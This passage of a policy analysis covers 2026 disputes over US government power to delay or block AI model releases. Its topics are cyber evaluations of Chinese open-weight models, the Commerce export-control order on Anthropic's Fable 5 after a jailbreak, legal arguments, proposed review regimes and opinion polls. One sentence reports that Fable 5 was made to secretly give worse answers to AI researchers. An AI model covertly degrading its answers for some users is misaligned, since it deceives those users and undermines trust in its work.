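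Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, was stronger but still behind the leading American models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious result on ExploitBench. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models. On the 32-step range, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so an open model could already break into a small, weakly defended network without help.

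By the end of the year, an open model had matched one of the two models that Commerce restricted in June. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model had performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences. On one of them, Kimi finished three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 finished two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That difference is too small to show that either model is better.

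Moonshot published the weights in November, so N for Mythos 5 was about five months on this measure. AISI thinks the gap between open and closed models has "broadly held" since July. The research group Epoch AI estimates a similar lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

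| Chinese model | Evaluator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Semgrep | Ahead of Claude Code at finding one kind of flaw |
| GLM-5.2 | Graphistry | Level with some proprietary setups on investigation tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | About four months behind on cyber ability |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Four to seven months behind |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Well behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Six to seven months behind |
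| Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI | Level with Mythos 5, about five months after its release |

As of June, the claim that China had caught up was true for some ways of finding and reproducing flaws, but not for the harder work of exploiting them. Amazon's jailbreak mostly involved finding flaws, which somewhat strengthens the case against the order to Anthropic. The case for a staggered release of Mythos depended on the ability to exploit flaws, where defenders had a lead of several months.

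Outsiders can check only part of this evidence. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and run it on ExploitBench. But they could not repeat CAISI's tests of the American models, because CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot get. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also relied partly on private tests. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Tencent's 15-point gain suggests such effort can make a large difference.

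Public tests don't cover models that Chinese developers have not released. Alex Stamos, who organised the June open letter, thinks it "quite possible" that these developers have very good ones, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The Chinese company 360 Technology said in June that it had built its own version of Mythos. If Chinese military hackers already had such a tool, delaying an American release would do little to protect people from them, but it could still help protect people from criminals who rely on models they can buy or download.

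### What defenders lose

Requests to find a software flaw look much the same whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it, so restricting one use tends to restrict the other. AI Village argued that the time between the report of a flaw and its first use in an attack had been shrinking for years, and that many independent developers relied on AI coding agents to keep up. Without the best agents, these developers take longer to fix flaws just as attackers are getting faster. One security researcher told Axios that he also used frontier models to learn what attackers would soon be able to do, and worried that restrictions would give defenders less warning.

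Defenders had substitutes in June. On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still under control, OpenAI released an update of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work that scored 85.6% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5. This weakens the claim that the order left defenders helpless, but also the case for the order itself, since the government let OpenAI offer an ability much like the one it had just taken away from Anthropic. Defenders can also benefit from open Chinese models. Hugging Face later used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems.

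A staggered release partly answers this objection because it gives some defenders early access to the model. Large companies get that access, but most of the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software would have to wait for the public release or for a partner with access to send them the flaws it had found.

### Rivals who do not have to wait

David Sacks, who warned in June against abandoning the pro-innovation strategy, put America's lead over China at only six to nine months. Delaying American releases by a few weeks as a precaution could use up that lead if Chinese companies face no similar delay.

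But a company can keep developing its next model while a launch is delayed. Even if each day of delay shortened the lead by a day, the 18 days of controls on Anthropic would have reduced it by only about a tenth of Sacks's lower estimate. AISI's finding that the gap had broadly held is weak evidence that the June delays did no lasting damage, at least in cybersecurity. Some specialists also doubt that China can catch up soon. Pukar Hamal, who runs the company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the most advanced chips and enough data.

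Chinese developers have not always released everything at once either. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), but the model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The companies made these decisions themselves, and the US government cannot count on them to do the same again.

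Aaron Levie, chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, was more worried about competition among American developers. He described a "very rapid treadmill of constant leapfrogging", in which each laboratory's new model forces the others to respond. If officials decide when a model comes out, a laboratory gains less by finishing first, and its rivals have less reason to hurry.

A two-week delay probably does not change those incentives much. According to Simon Willison, competition from GPT-5.6 Sol was still strong enough in July to make Anthropic include Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions. A delay of unknown length would weaken the incentives more, because a company could not tell whether finishing first would bring it any advantage. People who think the laboratories are already moving too fast, including Dario Amodei, would welcome some loss of competitive pressure.

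### Customers and investors

Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, said, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market." Paul Kedrosky, the venture capitalist who expected lower valuations, compared the government to a hall monitor "who is also diluting the punch". Anthropic's listing still went ahead, but nobody knows what investors would have paid if the government had stayed out.

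Much of the harm they described comes from uncertainty. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga and an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". A customer can plan around a review that always takes 30 days, but not around an order that arrives three days after launch and lasts until officials are satisfied.

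Unpredictable restrictions on American models also give American companies a reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a back-up. This may be a minor reason, because the House report attributes the spread of Chinese models to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance.

### Effects that nobody has measured

No published study appears to have measured how the June delays affected attacks, patching or market share. This would be hard to measure well because the delays lasted only 18 and 13 days, and during the first, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber and Commerce let some customers use Mythos 5 again. A researcher who found a change in attacks that month would struggle to tell which event caused it.

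Attacks were also rising for other reasons. The security company Huntress counted almost 15 times as many phishing attacks of one kind in the first four months of 2026 as in the second half of 2025, and linked much of the activity to kits that criminals sell by subscription. These attackers generally lacked the money and computing power for the most advanced models. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that many of the AI-written attacks researchers had seen in real use were not very good. Delaying a frontier model by a few weeks may make no difference to criminals like these.

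M is the figure most worth having. The companies that got Mythos in April could provide a first estimate by publishing how long they took to fix the flaws it found and how long their customers took to install the fixes. Until somebody does, the 13 weeks in the example above are only an assumption, and so is any estimate of how much danger a two-week delay removes.

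## Who should decide on a release, and under what rules

Nobody has measured how much danger a delay removes, so any decision to hold back a model rests on poor evidence. In 2026, even supporters of testing frontier models disagreed about who should make that decision. Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed compulsory testing in June, but only Anthropic's plan would let the government stop a release.

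### The case for public authority

A developer collects the revenue from an early launch, but if criminals misuse the model, much of the damage falls on people who had no say in the release, such as patients at a hospital whose computers attackers have locked. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will therefore tend to launch too early, even if everyone who works there is honest. It may also lose customers to competitors if it waits.

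OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June as a blueprint for a federal law, accepts the principle that no single laboratory should decide how fast AI advances. It also argues for a government role on practical grounds, because the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can copy.

Courts could instead make developers pay for harm afterwards, but a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique with the same title as the blueprint, Khan (2026) adds that liability cannot undo a biological attack. She also doubts that the government can use its advantages yet, because testers would need security clearances and agencies would need ways to share secret data with them.

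Dario Amodei came to support binding rules late. In his 10 June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalled that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so a law might have targeted the wrong ones. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policy, where he thought a rigid list of requirements could direct 95% of compliance work to things that hardly mattered. Mythos convinced him that the risks had arrived. He now compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if their makers are careless.

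Some of Trump's own supporters also called for government control. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Steve Bannon and more than 60 others signed a letter in May urging Trump to test and approve powerful models before release.

### What officials might do with the power

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, doubts that politicians can judge a jailbreak. He wrote in *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the officials who dealt with Fable 5 had little time, little technical background and a prejudice against the company. Kahn noted in May that even the specialists at CAISI may lack access to classified information or to the security agencies' knowledge of hacking. Commerce and the intelligence agencies were also fighting over who should do the testing.

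This is a good argument for giving the job to a well-equipped technical body, and a weaker one for leaving the decision with developers, who have the expertise but are also under commercial pressure.

Officials might also favour some companies over others. In May the government was scrutinising Anthropic's plans for Mythos more closely than OpenAI's wider programme for GPT-5.5, although Kahn reported that the two models were almost equally capable in tests. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* described a "cloud of suspicion" that senior officials were picking favourites for personal and political reasons. The later request to OpenAI makes simple favouritism less likely, but officials cannot easily disprove the charge if they keep their evidence secret.

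In May, David Sacks warned Trump that voluntary testing would work as a licensing system and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the order, and Trump postponed signing it. Ten days after he eventually signed it, his administration used compulsion, and Sacks defended the decision.

*The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, called the directive the "mandatory preclearance regime" that the order had disclaimed. That does not quite prove Sacks right, since the Commerce Department acted under a 2018 export law that it could have used even if the voluntary process had never existed. Better support for his fear came in July, when Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler reminded companies what could happen if they avoided the voluntary path.

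### The charge of informal licensing

Ball thought the executive order had created a de facto licensing regime as soon as Trump signed it. By late June, according to Roytburg and Nolan, he was saying the country had had an "informal" one since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime" that officials had assembled from laws written for other purposes.

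Ball explained the problem with a parable about a country that has drug companies but no drug regulator. One company warns that its new cancer drug is lethal at a slightly higher dose. The government offers a voluntary safety review, which the company skips. A few patients are hospitalized but none die, and the government bans the drug indefinitely without making clear what would get the ban lifted.

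The real Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unlike the one in the parable, must rely on reasons that Congress has listed, explain in writing what is wrong with a drug, and let the maker appeal within the agency and then to the courts. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited legal provisions but gave no details of the security concern behind the order. The parable is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, though, because the company had let government testers attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

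The complaint about missing rules is well founded, but it is harder to show that every developer needs permission. Ball argued that companies at the frontier now need "an explicit green light" in practice, whatever the order says, and OpenAI behaved as if that were true. In August the advocacy group ARI (2026), which wants federal AI safeguards, went further and wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. The public record by then showed interventions against two companies, which is weak evidence for "regularly". The companies that delayed releases that autumn said the decisions were their own.

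Roytburg and Nolan reported that critics feared a company harmed by such a system would have no legal recourse. A company can sue over a binding order, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency. Anthropic would have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. OpenAI had less recourse because it had agreed to a request and had no order to challenge.

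Some supporters of regulation were as angry as its opponents. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, published in Transformer by a writer who claims to have backed every serious attempt at reviewable AI oversight, called export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available.

### Whether export law covered the directive

Commerce can restrict exports, so the legal dispute is about whether letting a foreigner use an AI model is an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog reasons as follows:

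1. Of the letter's two legal grounds, the one about military intelligence services applies only to certain countries, whereas the order covered every foreign national. Lutnick did not explain which military uses he had in mind.
2. Even if the models are controlled technology, there must still be an export. Inside the United States, sharing something with a foreigner counts as one only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code.
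3. In 2016 Commerce explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. Its older position on cloud software points the same way.
4. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. If that is not a release, Commerce had no authority to shut out foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights are a different case.
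5. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories use a model's answers for distillation, so access gives away the technology after all. But the rule on releases exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, distillation should not make access one.

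Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for widely distributed software. Sanctions law would not have given the government an easy alternative either. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred the government from using sanctions law against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The essay concludes that the directive's legal basis was novel and uncertain.

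Legion Legaltech, the customer that sued on 23 June, made similar arguments. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left a court little to decide.

The most careful defence of the government's authority is partial. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework "facially plausible" and separated three things Commerce might want to control, including weights and the model's answers. Weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them, so controlling them would mainly stop Anthropic's foreign staff from working, including people who might be needed to fix the jailbreak. Some answers might also qualify, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and instructions for a cyberattack tool could count.

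Justifying a ban on all access also requires arguing that Anthropic's filters were too unreliable to block only the dangerous answers. The legal question then depends again on how serious the jailbreak was, which is disputed. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein's theory would therefore be a better defense of a narrower order than of the one Lutnick sent.

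Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the government's case for speed. If officials believed that a jailbreak was giving foreigners access to hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop the export first and settle the technical questions later. This justifies acting within a day only if access is an export and somebody later settles those questions, but Commerce never published a finding about the jailbreak.

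According to S&P Global, the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement.

Rozenshtein thought Congress should pass a law if the federal government wanted to switch frontier models on and off. There were many ideas about what that law should say.

### Five designs for review

| Design | Who decides | By what test | How fast | What appeal |
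|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statutory process | An agency, perhaps only by going to court | Four listed violations, one of them a finding of significant catastrophic risk | No fixed wait before launch; faster lawsuits for imminent dangers | Expedited review by a court |
| OpenAI's mandatory evaluation | The developer, after CAISI has tested the model | CAISI's assessment of severe risks and safeguards | A deadline in the statute; the developer may launch if CAISI misses it | Little need, since CAISI cannot block a launch |
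| Private certification | Private bodies that the government authorises | Technical standards that those bodies develop under public oversight | No compulsory wait, since developers opt in | A developer can launch uncertified, without the legal protection |
| Drug-style approval | A government agency | The developer proves that the model is safe | Seven to eight years is typical for drugs | Within the agency, then the courts |
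| Regulation of uses | The authority responsible for each use | The law on that use | No wait for the model itself | The usual appeal against that authority |

**Anthropic's process** would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic (2026) describes it in a framework published with Amodei's essay. The framework focuses on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review.

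The agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, or if its evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

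One optional safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk. This would have prevented officials from recalling Fable 5 because of a report from Amazon, but it would also prevent them from acting if they spotted a real danger that the evaluators had missed. The plan is also less strict than the comparison with aircraft implies. The evaluator mainly reviews the periodic risk report, whereas an airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified it.

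OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to test the most capable models before release, once the office has the staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. Khan thinks this makes "mandatory" closer to "advisory". She criticizes the deadline most sharply, because a developer could launch without penalty whenever CAISI was too busy to finish in time, so the checks would be weakest when the office had the most models to examine. She suggests a limited extension instead.

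OpenAI also wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could override those state laws years before the federal tests work, because there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI systems' progress in improving themselves. Anthropic would accept federal law replacing state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict as Anthropic's own strongest proposals.

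Ball prefers **private certification**. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, under government supervision, certify developers that choose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Amodei would accept private evaluators, but Anthropic's framework rejects legal immunity for companies that comply.

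Ball took the idea from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Her *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) calls for such "regulatory markets", as well as registers of frontier models and autonomous agents. In these markets, the public decides through politics how much risk to accept, and competing private regulators work out how to keep risk to that level.

Ball illustrated the division with Fable 5. Anthropic at first made the model secretly give worse answers to people working on advanced AI, but backed down after complaints. Ball thought people could judge whether that treatment was fair through ordinary politics, but that rating a jailbreak required specialists.

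Developers may choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, Anthropic's framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones at random in important cases. Khan questions whether a private market is necessary. Outside assessors are useful when the government has too many products to check, but there are only about five frontier developers, so government testers might start sooner and be more independent. Congress has leaned towards outside assessors so far. The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would require third-party audits, according to EY.

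White House support for **drug-style approval** was brief. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quoted Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, as saying on 6 May that models should reach the public after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

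Clinical trials account for much of the seven to eight years that a drug takes, so a model would need far less time. But even a one-year review would be slow in a field where an open Chinese model matched Mythos 5 on some tests after five months. The standard of proof matters as much as speed. No developer can show that its model resists every jailbreak, so "proven safe" would have to mean that the benefits outweigh the remaining risks, as it does for drugs with side effects.

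**Regulation of uses** would govern what people do with models rather than the models themselves. For example, a bank that used AI to assess loans would answer to banking regulators. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report supporters' argument that this approach spares developers from licences and leaves them free to experiment. It works best when the user is a business that a regulator can find. It does little to stop a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers, since that is already illegal.

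Ball and Ramakrishnan reject both this approach and the regulation of particular models. They would regulate large AI developers as companies, including how they manage risk. Anthropic's thresholds for revenue and research spending move in that direction, as does ARI's proposal to hold each covered developer's safety framework to minimum federal standards. Such rules could catch a careless company before it has a dangerous product, but they would not by themselves determine whether a particular model is ready for release.

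### Whether incumbents want rules that hurt rivals

Large developers can afford auditors and lawyers, so they may welcome rules that keep smaller companies out. Khan calls the audits and tests that OpenAI's blueprint would require a "tollbooth" that a start-up would face when it reached the frontier. The burden on start-ups depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays, and the blueprint leaves both open. Anthropic's thresholds are high enough to exempt universities and nearly all start-ups. Khan also says incident reporting would be hard to apply to open-weight models, because their developers cannot see how people use them. That rule would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than many of their open-source rivals.

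The evidence is better for another kind of capture, in which companies help write the tests they must pass. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with frontier developers and to use the developers' own measurements. CAISI would probably also have to hire people from the companies it tests, since few others have the skills. Khan concludes that a neutral law based on industry's benchmarks would in effect be industry's law. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, told Axios that laboratories might also try to "game" the benchmarks.

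State legislation so far fits this worry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. Lobbying could explain this, but so could legislators' preference for requirements they know companies can meet.

Commercial interest also explains opposition to rules. Musk and Zuckerberg were both developing advanced models when they lobbied Trump against the testing order in May, while Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Both sides had commercial interests, so suspicion of their motives cannot show which was right.

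### Whether Anthropic asked for it

Two days before the shutdown, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks. He limited this power to the four dangers in Anthropic's framework and called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the events of 12 June gave Amodei exactly what he had asked for. In this reading, the government blocked a model, Amazon was the third party, the danger was a cyberattack, and the courts provided the protection because Anthropic was free to sue.

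The comparison fails because Anthropic's framework requires a third-party evaluator with no financial interest in the developer, and Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon had also reported a single jailbreak, which is much less than an assessment of the model's overall risk.

Anthropic had proposed protections beyond the ordinary law four days before Gyges wrote that, to his knowledge, it never had. Its framework suggested that the agency should have to win in court before acting in most cases, treat equally capable models alike and face fast judicial review. Suing Commerce after it has acted, under a law that limits such challenges, is a poor substitute for these protections.

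The essay cannot have started the affair either. Amodei published it on 10 June, the day after Fable 5 came out, and the Washington Post reports that the NSA was pushing for export controls before that release. Anthropic's earlier warnings about Mythos may well have contributed.

Gyges's stronger complaint is that Anthropic kept asking for government power over AI after a change of government. Whoever wins the next election would inherit a power to block models. Anthropic offered its protections as options that legislators could "mix and match", so Congress could pass the blocking power and omit most of the protections.

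## What polls show about government control of AI releases

Most Americans support the power to block AI models that Gyges worried any future administration would inherit. In June 2026, 80% of adults supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a polling company's summary of its own survey. But in other polls, most people disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI or doubted that government policy would ensure its proper use.

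### Blocking, delaying and reviewing a release

Verasight questioned 1,690 adults while the Commerce Department's controls on Anthropic were in force, and has published slightly different accounts of the results. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) puts support for the blocking power at 81%, one point higher than elsewhere, and gives the interview dates as 18 to 29 June instead of ending on 19 June. The extra point is probably due to rounding, because 45% supported the power strongly and 36% less strongly. The dates make little difference here, since Commerce kept the controls until 30 June.

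People can support such a power without approving of how Commerce used it. Respondents were considering a system already found to be risky, whereas in June the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable 5 was risky. When Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in a safety dispute between the government and AI companies, only 49% chose the government, while about 16% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. So at least 31% of the sample supported the power to block a risky system but did not say the government should have the final say in disputes about safety.

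Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to determine whether Anthropic's model was safe. The government led by 30% to 14%, but the remaining 56% did not feel familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. More people supported independent review before deployment (89%) than government blocking.

Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review process. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports that 65% of likely voters preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. The institute finished its interviews on 11 June, the day before Commerce acted against Anthropic, so the shutdown cannot have influenced the answers.

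Voters in the same survey preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs to a light-touch approach, by 68% to 20%. The formal review was roughly Kevin Hassett's idea. But they preferred mandatory safety standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%. When the institute offered only the ban or no regulation, voters preferred the ban by 63% to 17%.

Republicans, whose party usually favours light regulation, also supported compulsory testing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation surveyed 750 Republican voters in early May for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026). It found that 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, while 17% preferred voluntary testing by companies. If national security experts determined that a new system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat, 81% would let the government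 delay its release until the company had dealt with the risk.

In *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* (Rocco), the group presented these figures as support for safeguards that the White House was then considering.

Polls found similar majorities in competitive states and districts, where politicians have the most reason to care about them. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* found that 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races supported regulatory guardrails, while 6% favoured no regulation. In July the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported a large survey in which battleground voters favoured a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. In October more than 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio backed AI safety measures (Stanciuc,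 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*).

Someone could want both guardrails and a new agency without wanting officials to decide when a model comes out. The June answers about required review and blocking are better evidence of whether people want officials to have that power.

### Regulation, speed and Trump's record

Pollsters with no cause to promote have found about as much support for rules as advocacy groups have, so the groups' results are not due to their choice of questions. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in late September, 86% of adults said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed.

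A Bloomberg report on the same poll, published in Claims Journal as *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), adds that 81% put safety before innovation. But 69% also thought it was important to stay ahead of China, and the report noted that it was unclear whether people would choose safety or staying ahead if they had to give one up. David Sacks says regulation forces the country to make that choice.

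Gallup found that 97% of Americans thought AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only slightly over half said the government should write them. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI rules extremely or very urgent. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Such an agency would presumably be harder for one president to direct than the Commerce Department.

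Most people also think the government has done too little. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 68% held this view in June and July, while 8% thought the government had done too much. Annenberg uses a probability-based panel, meaning its members are randomly selected. The AI Policy Institute relies on people who volunteer for online surveys, so Annenberg's figures are a safer guide to the whole population.

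*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports another probability-based survey, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose having companies stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

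The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported much more support for stopping development. Just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Many who support a pause might choose a slowdown instead if a pollster offered that option, as Quinnipiac did.

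A power over releases would satisfy these people only partly, because delaying a launch need not slow development.

Most respondents in two polls disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. The Associated Press's story on its poll, published in Fortune as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), reported 67% disapproval, and Labow gives 31% approval. In *Trump and AI*, a mid-September survey of likely voters, 52% disapproved, 19% approved and 29% were not sure. In May, before the executive order, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found that two-thirds of adults were doubtful about government policy.

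*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 66% wanted more regulation in October and 12% wanted less.

The table sets out the main results. Quotation marks show the pollster's own words, and all dates are in 2026.

| Source | Dates | Sample | Sponsor | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
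| Verasight | 18–19 June | 1,690 adults | Verasight | Should the federal government have authority to block a system found to pose a risk? | Support 80% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June | 1,690 adults | Verasight | Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Verasight | 18–19 June | 1,690 adults | Verasight | "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | Government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough 56% |
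| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June | 1,007 likely voters | AI Policy Institute (advocacy) | Should government review of the most capable models be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 13% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 8–10 May | 750 Republican voters | Americans for Responsible Innovation (advocacy) | "Which approach would you prefer for oversight of advanced AI systems?" | Testing required by law 71%, voluntary testing 17%, no testing standards 12% |
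| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 8–10 May | 750 Republican voters | Americans for Responsible Innovation (advocacy) | If experts find a serious threat, should the government have "the authority to delay public release"? | Yes 81%, no 8%, not sure 10% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adults | University of Pennsylvania | Has the government done too little, too much or "about the right amount" to regulate AI? | Too little 68%, right amount 22%, too much 8% |
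| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Quinnipiac University | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development"? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Labow | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Associated Press and NORC | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, too slowly 8% |
| Fortune | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Associated Press and NORC | Do you approve of Trump's handling of AI? | Disapprove 67% |
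| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September | 1,007 likely voters | Not named | "Do you approve or disapprove of Donald Trump’s handling of AI policy?" | Approve 19%, disapprove 52%, not sure 29% |
| CBS News | 13–15 May | 2,064 adults | CBS News | Will government policy make sure that people use AI appropriately? | Certainly or probably not: two-thirds |
| Navigator Research | October | US adults | Navigator Research (progressive) | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | More 66%, less 12% |

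### Party, age and gender

Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on whether the government should be able to stop a dangerous release. In Verasight's survey, 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans supported giving it that power, and almost equal shares would give the government the final say in a dispute. The AI Policy Institute found that 72% of each party supported mandatory safety testing before release.

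The partisan gap widens when pollsters ask people to judge how things are going. Annenberg found that 80% of Democrats but 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. According to Labow, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. With a Republican in the White House, such questions are partly about the president, which gives Republicans a reason to answer more favorably.

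Trump's position may also have made pre-release review more attractive to his own voters. *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order*, in the conservative Daily Signal, reported a 7 May poll in which 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Kamala Harris voters supported vetting AI models before deployment. The security argument also appeals more to Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, they were nine points more likely than Democrats to support national security testing, but Democrats were six points more likely to want the government to lead on safety standards.

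Trust in the two sides of the Anthropic dispute depended more on party. Republicans trusted the government over the company by 38% to 9%, a wider margin than in the whole sample. But Verasight reported that Democrats also leaned towards the government, even though Trump's officials were openly feuding with the company.

The effect of age is less clear because the polls disagree. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of likely voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Young voters were also less likely to support required federal review, at 50%. In the Associated Press poll, however, people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI than people over 60. In the Annenberg poll, the youngest group was the most likely to expect AI to harm the country (47%) and to say the government had done too little (74%).

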